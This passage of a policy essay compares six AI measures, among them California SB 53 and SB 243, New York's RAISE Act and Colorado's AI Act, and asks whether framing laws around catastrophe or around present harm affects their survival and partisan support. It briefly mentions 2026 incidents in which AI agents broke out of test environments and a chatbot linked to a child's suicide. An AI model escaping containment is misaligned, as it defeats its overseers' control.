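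Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from the problem, if its causes also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it had stopped being exciting. AI fraud fits all three conditions fairly well. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, but like the next pandemic, it has no victims yet to keep public attention on it.

Downs also noticed that the agencies and programs a government sets up during the alarm often outlast it, so a policy can keep its staff and budget after the public has lost interest.

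In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the focusing events that set off such alarms. He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal a possible harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. One was the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Birkland found that events had less effect on policy where no organized group was ready to use them.

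A single death can be a focusing event, but an annual loss cannot, because it doesn't happen on any particular day. This gives present-harm messages with a known victim an advantage over a true chronic cost frame. Advocates of the catastrophe frame need a near miss, such as the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments.

### Six measures and what became of them

Three of the measures below responded mainly to possible catastrophes and three to present harm.

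| Measure | Harm | Vote | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | Senate 29–8, Assembly 59–7 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Catastrophe | Senate 58–1, Assembly 119–22 | Maximum fines cut by 90%; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| UK AI Safety Institute (2023) | Mainly catastrophe | None; a government decision | Renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025; still operating |
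| California SB 243 (2025) | Chatbots and children | Senate 33–3, Assembly 59–1 | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Discrimination | House 41–22 | Postponed, then replaced by a narrower law due in January 2027 |
| Tucson's refusal of a data center (2025) | Water and power use | Unanimous council vote | The developer pursued the project outside the city |

#### Catastrophe

California's law, SB 53, followed a much more demanding bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. That 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required the developers of the most powerful models to test them, be able to shut them down promptly and undergo yearly outside audits. SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

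Legislators weakened even this version after lobbying by the technology industry, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. Late amendments also narrowed which employees the whistleblower rules protect, according to Winshell’s (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains why California's law requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. Acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. This justification should hold up well even if nothing terrible happens, because the law's purpose is to find out how large the danger is.

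The state is also considering additions to the law. Moses reports that in September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent checks and kill switches. Both measures resemble parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

In New York, supporters of the RAISE Act warned of bioweapons and automated crime. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* also quotes an international report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". But according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), when the bill passed the Senate, its sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, asked whether parents would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. This everyday comparison may have won some of the votes for a law about catastrophe.

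Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's AI safety and transparency bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, says industry pressure helped weaken the final text. Fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so the largest fine is at most 0.6% of a year's revenue.

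The state is nevertheless preparing to enforce it. A registration portal for developers opened in November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

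Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, around the time of a summit on the dangers of advanced AI. In February 2025 a new government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or free speech. The institute kept its staff and continued its work on catastrophe, including loss of control. Among present harms, it dropped bias and added others, including fraud. Because Parliament never gave the institute a legal basis, a future government could close it without a vote.

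#### Present harm

SB 243 had a focusing event of the kind Birkland described. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot, testified for the bill. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, and it allows families to sue. Some child safety groups withdrew their support before the final vote because amendments had removed stronger rules, including limits on features that encourage compulsive use.

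Colorado's AI Act had no comparable victim. It required companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and health care to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected.

The difference may have more to do with how many opponents each law had than with the kind of harm it addressed. California's and New York's catastrophe laws restrict a few very large developers. Colorado's law would have applied to ordinary employers, banks and hospitals, many of which had never lobbied about AI.

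Local campaigns against data centers have been more forceful. Data Center Watch, which tracks them, estimates that opposition blocked or delayed about $156 billion of projects in 2025. But a delayed project may still go ahead, and a rejected one can move to another jurisdiction, as happened in Tucson. A city council can also protect its own water without addressing the harm AI does elsewhere.

#### Washington's response

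All the state laws also faced federal opposition. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Trump signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the order, Trump criticized Colorado's law by name but proposed that a future federal law not override state rules on child safety or most state rules on data centers. The administration therefore opposed one kind of present-harm law and spared two others. Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

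### Which harms divide the parties?

Support that depends on one party may last only until the next election. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in 2021 and 2022. About 65% thought it better to start regulating AI then than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But the parties differed on how to regulate it, as 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans favored formal government regulation.

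They also disagreed about some uses of AI. These are the shares who thought the risks outweighed the benefits:

| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Automating jobs | 30% | 18% |

Only about 43 of the legislators were Democrats, so the 12-point gap over jobs could be due to chance. The gaps over weapons and policing are too large for that.

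Four laws that Jacobson and colleagues studied suggest that raising the issue of race can turn agreement into a partisan fight. In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial first argued that the software could be racially biased. Opponents said the supporters were inventing a problem. The sponsor dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, kept the requirement to disclose how it worked, and won unanimous support. In Illinois, a 2019 law requiring notice and consent for the use of AI in job interviews had support from both parties, but an amendment two years later that required some employers to report applicants' race drew Republican opposition.

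In 2021, Colorado legislators passed a law on discrimination by insurance software on a party-line vote. The next year, some Republicans voted for tougher restrictions on facial recognition. The insurance vote showed how divisive a law about discrimination could be, three years before the state passed its AI Act.

The RAISE Act won much more support across party lines. Democrats held 41 of the 63 seats in New York's Senate, so at least 17 Republicans voted for it. In the same session, a bill against AI discrimination died in the Assembly, City & State's *Albany Agenda* (2025) reported. These outcomes and the near-unanimous votes for SB 243 suggest that parties divide over an AI harm when it is part of an existing dispute between them, whether the harm is present or distant.

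However, some of the agreement may exist because the remedies are mild. Jacobson and colleagues warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which one party sees a disclosure rule as a first step and the other sees it as a way to avoid anything stricter. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mostly disclosure laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, but a later bill with binding safety standards might lose that kind of support.

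*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) found no link between political ideology and either support for regulating AI or a preference for safety over innovation in a survey of 14,239 members of the public in seven countries. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared most about safety. But the analysis of ideology pooled all seven countries, and only about 2,000 participants were American, so it could have missed a split in the United States. Jacobson and colleagues cite other recent surveys that show American voters dividing by party.

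### Which concerns mattered in the 2026 midterms?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties had campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centers. Extinction was not among these themes. Jobs and children had also come first and second in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test.

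Candidates choose subjects they think voters already care about, so this is better evidence of what campaign staff believe than of what changes votes. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, in the newsletter Transformer, AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The article also found that campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. That could reflect their messages, or just which candidates they backed in a very good year for Democrats.

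The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before, but Trump would still have to sign it. Concern about jobs and electricity costs could help pass a law that also covers catastrophe, or it could fill the agenda with narrower bills on those two issues.

### Do laws about present harm grow?

Some advocates hope that a law about a familiar harm will gradually expand to cover larger risks, and they often cite Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell died in 2017 at age 14 after seeing a lot of material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father campaigned for years, a coroner found in 2022 that the material had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023.

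The Act has lasted. A Conservative government passed it, and the Labour government elected in 2024 kept it and made it stricter. Critics called it censorship, and more than half a million people signed a petition for its repeal, but ministers refused to do so. In 2026, after X's chatbot Grok produced sexualized images of real people, ministers moved to bring AI chatbots more fully under the Act. They also sought faster removal of intimate images and new powers to limit children's access to online services.

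These additions extend the Act to more services and more kinds of harmful content. None of them lets the regulator, Ofcom, test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or inspect a system that a company uses only internally. Meanwhile, a broader British AI bill stalled. The Act is good evidence that a law about present harm can survive and grow, but so far it provides no evidence that such a law will extend to catastrophes.

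The gap exists in California too. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that contributes to one child's death falls far below that threshold. SB 243 covers that kind of harm, but not an AI agent that escapes from a company's test environment, because a test environment has no customers to protect.

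### Why six measures can't settle it

If the frame made no difference and exactly three of the six measures kept most of their force, the chance that those three would be the catastrophe measures would be 1 in 20, and the chance that all three would come from either group would be 1 in 10. Even a perfect split would therefore be weak evidence that the frame matters, and the actual record is far from a perfect split. SB 243 and SB 53 are both in force, while RAISE lost most of its fines and Colorado's law lost most of its content.

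The measures also differ in almost everything besides the harm they address. Some bind five or six companies, others thousands. Some require a published document, while others would have required a company to change how it makes decisions. Sponsors mixed their arguments, as Gounardes did, and chose them to suit the colleagues they had to persuade.

Studying only laws that passed adds another bias. American states considered more than 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, but Jacobson and colleagues studied four that became law, and acknowledge that they could not observe bills that died in party fights. For a better test, researchers could collect every AI bill from several years of state sessions, record the harms that each sponsor described when introducing it, and compare bills that asked for similar remedies from similar companies. They could then follow each bill through amendments, votes,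 delays and repeals, with enough cases to see whether the sponsor's original argument predicted the outcome.
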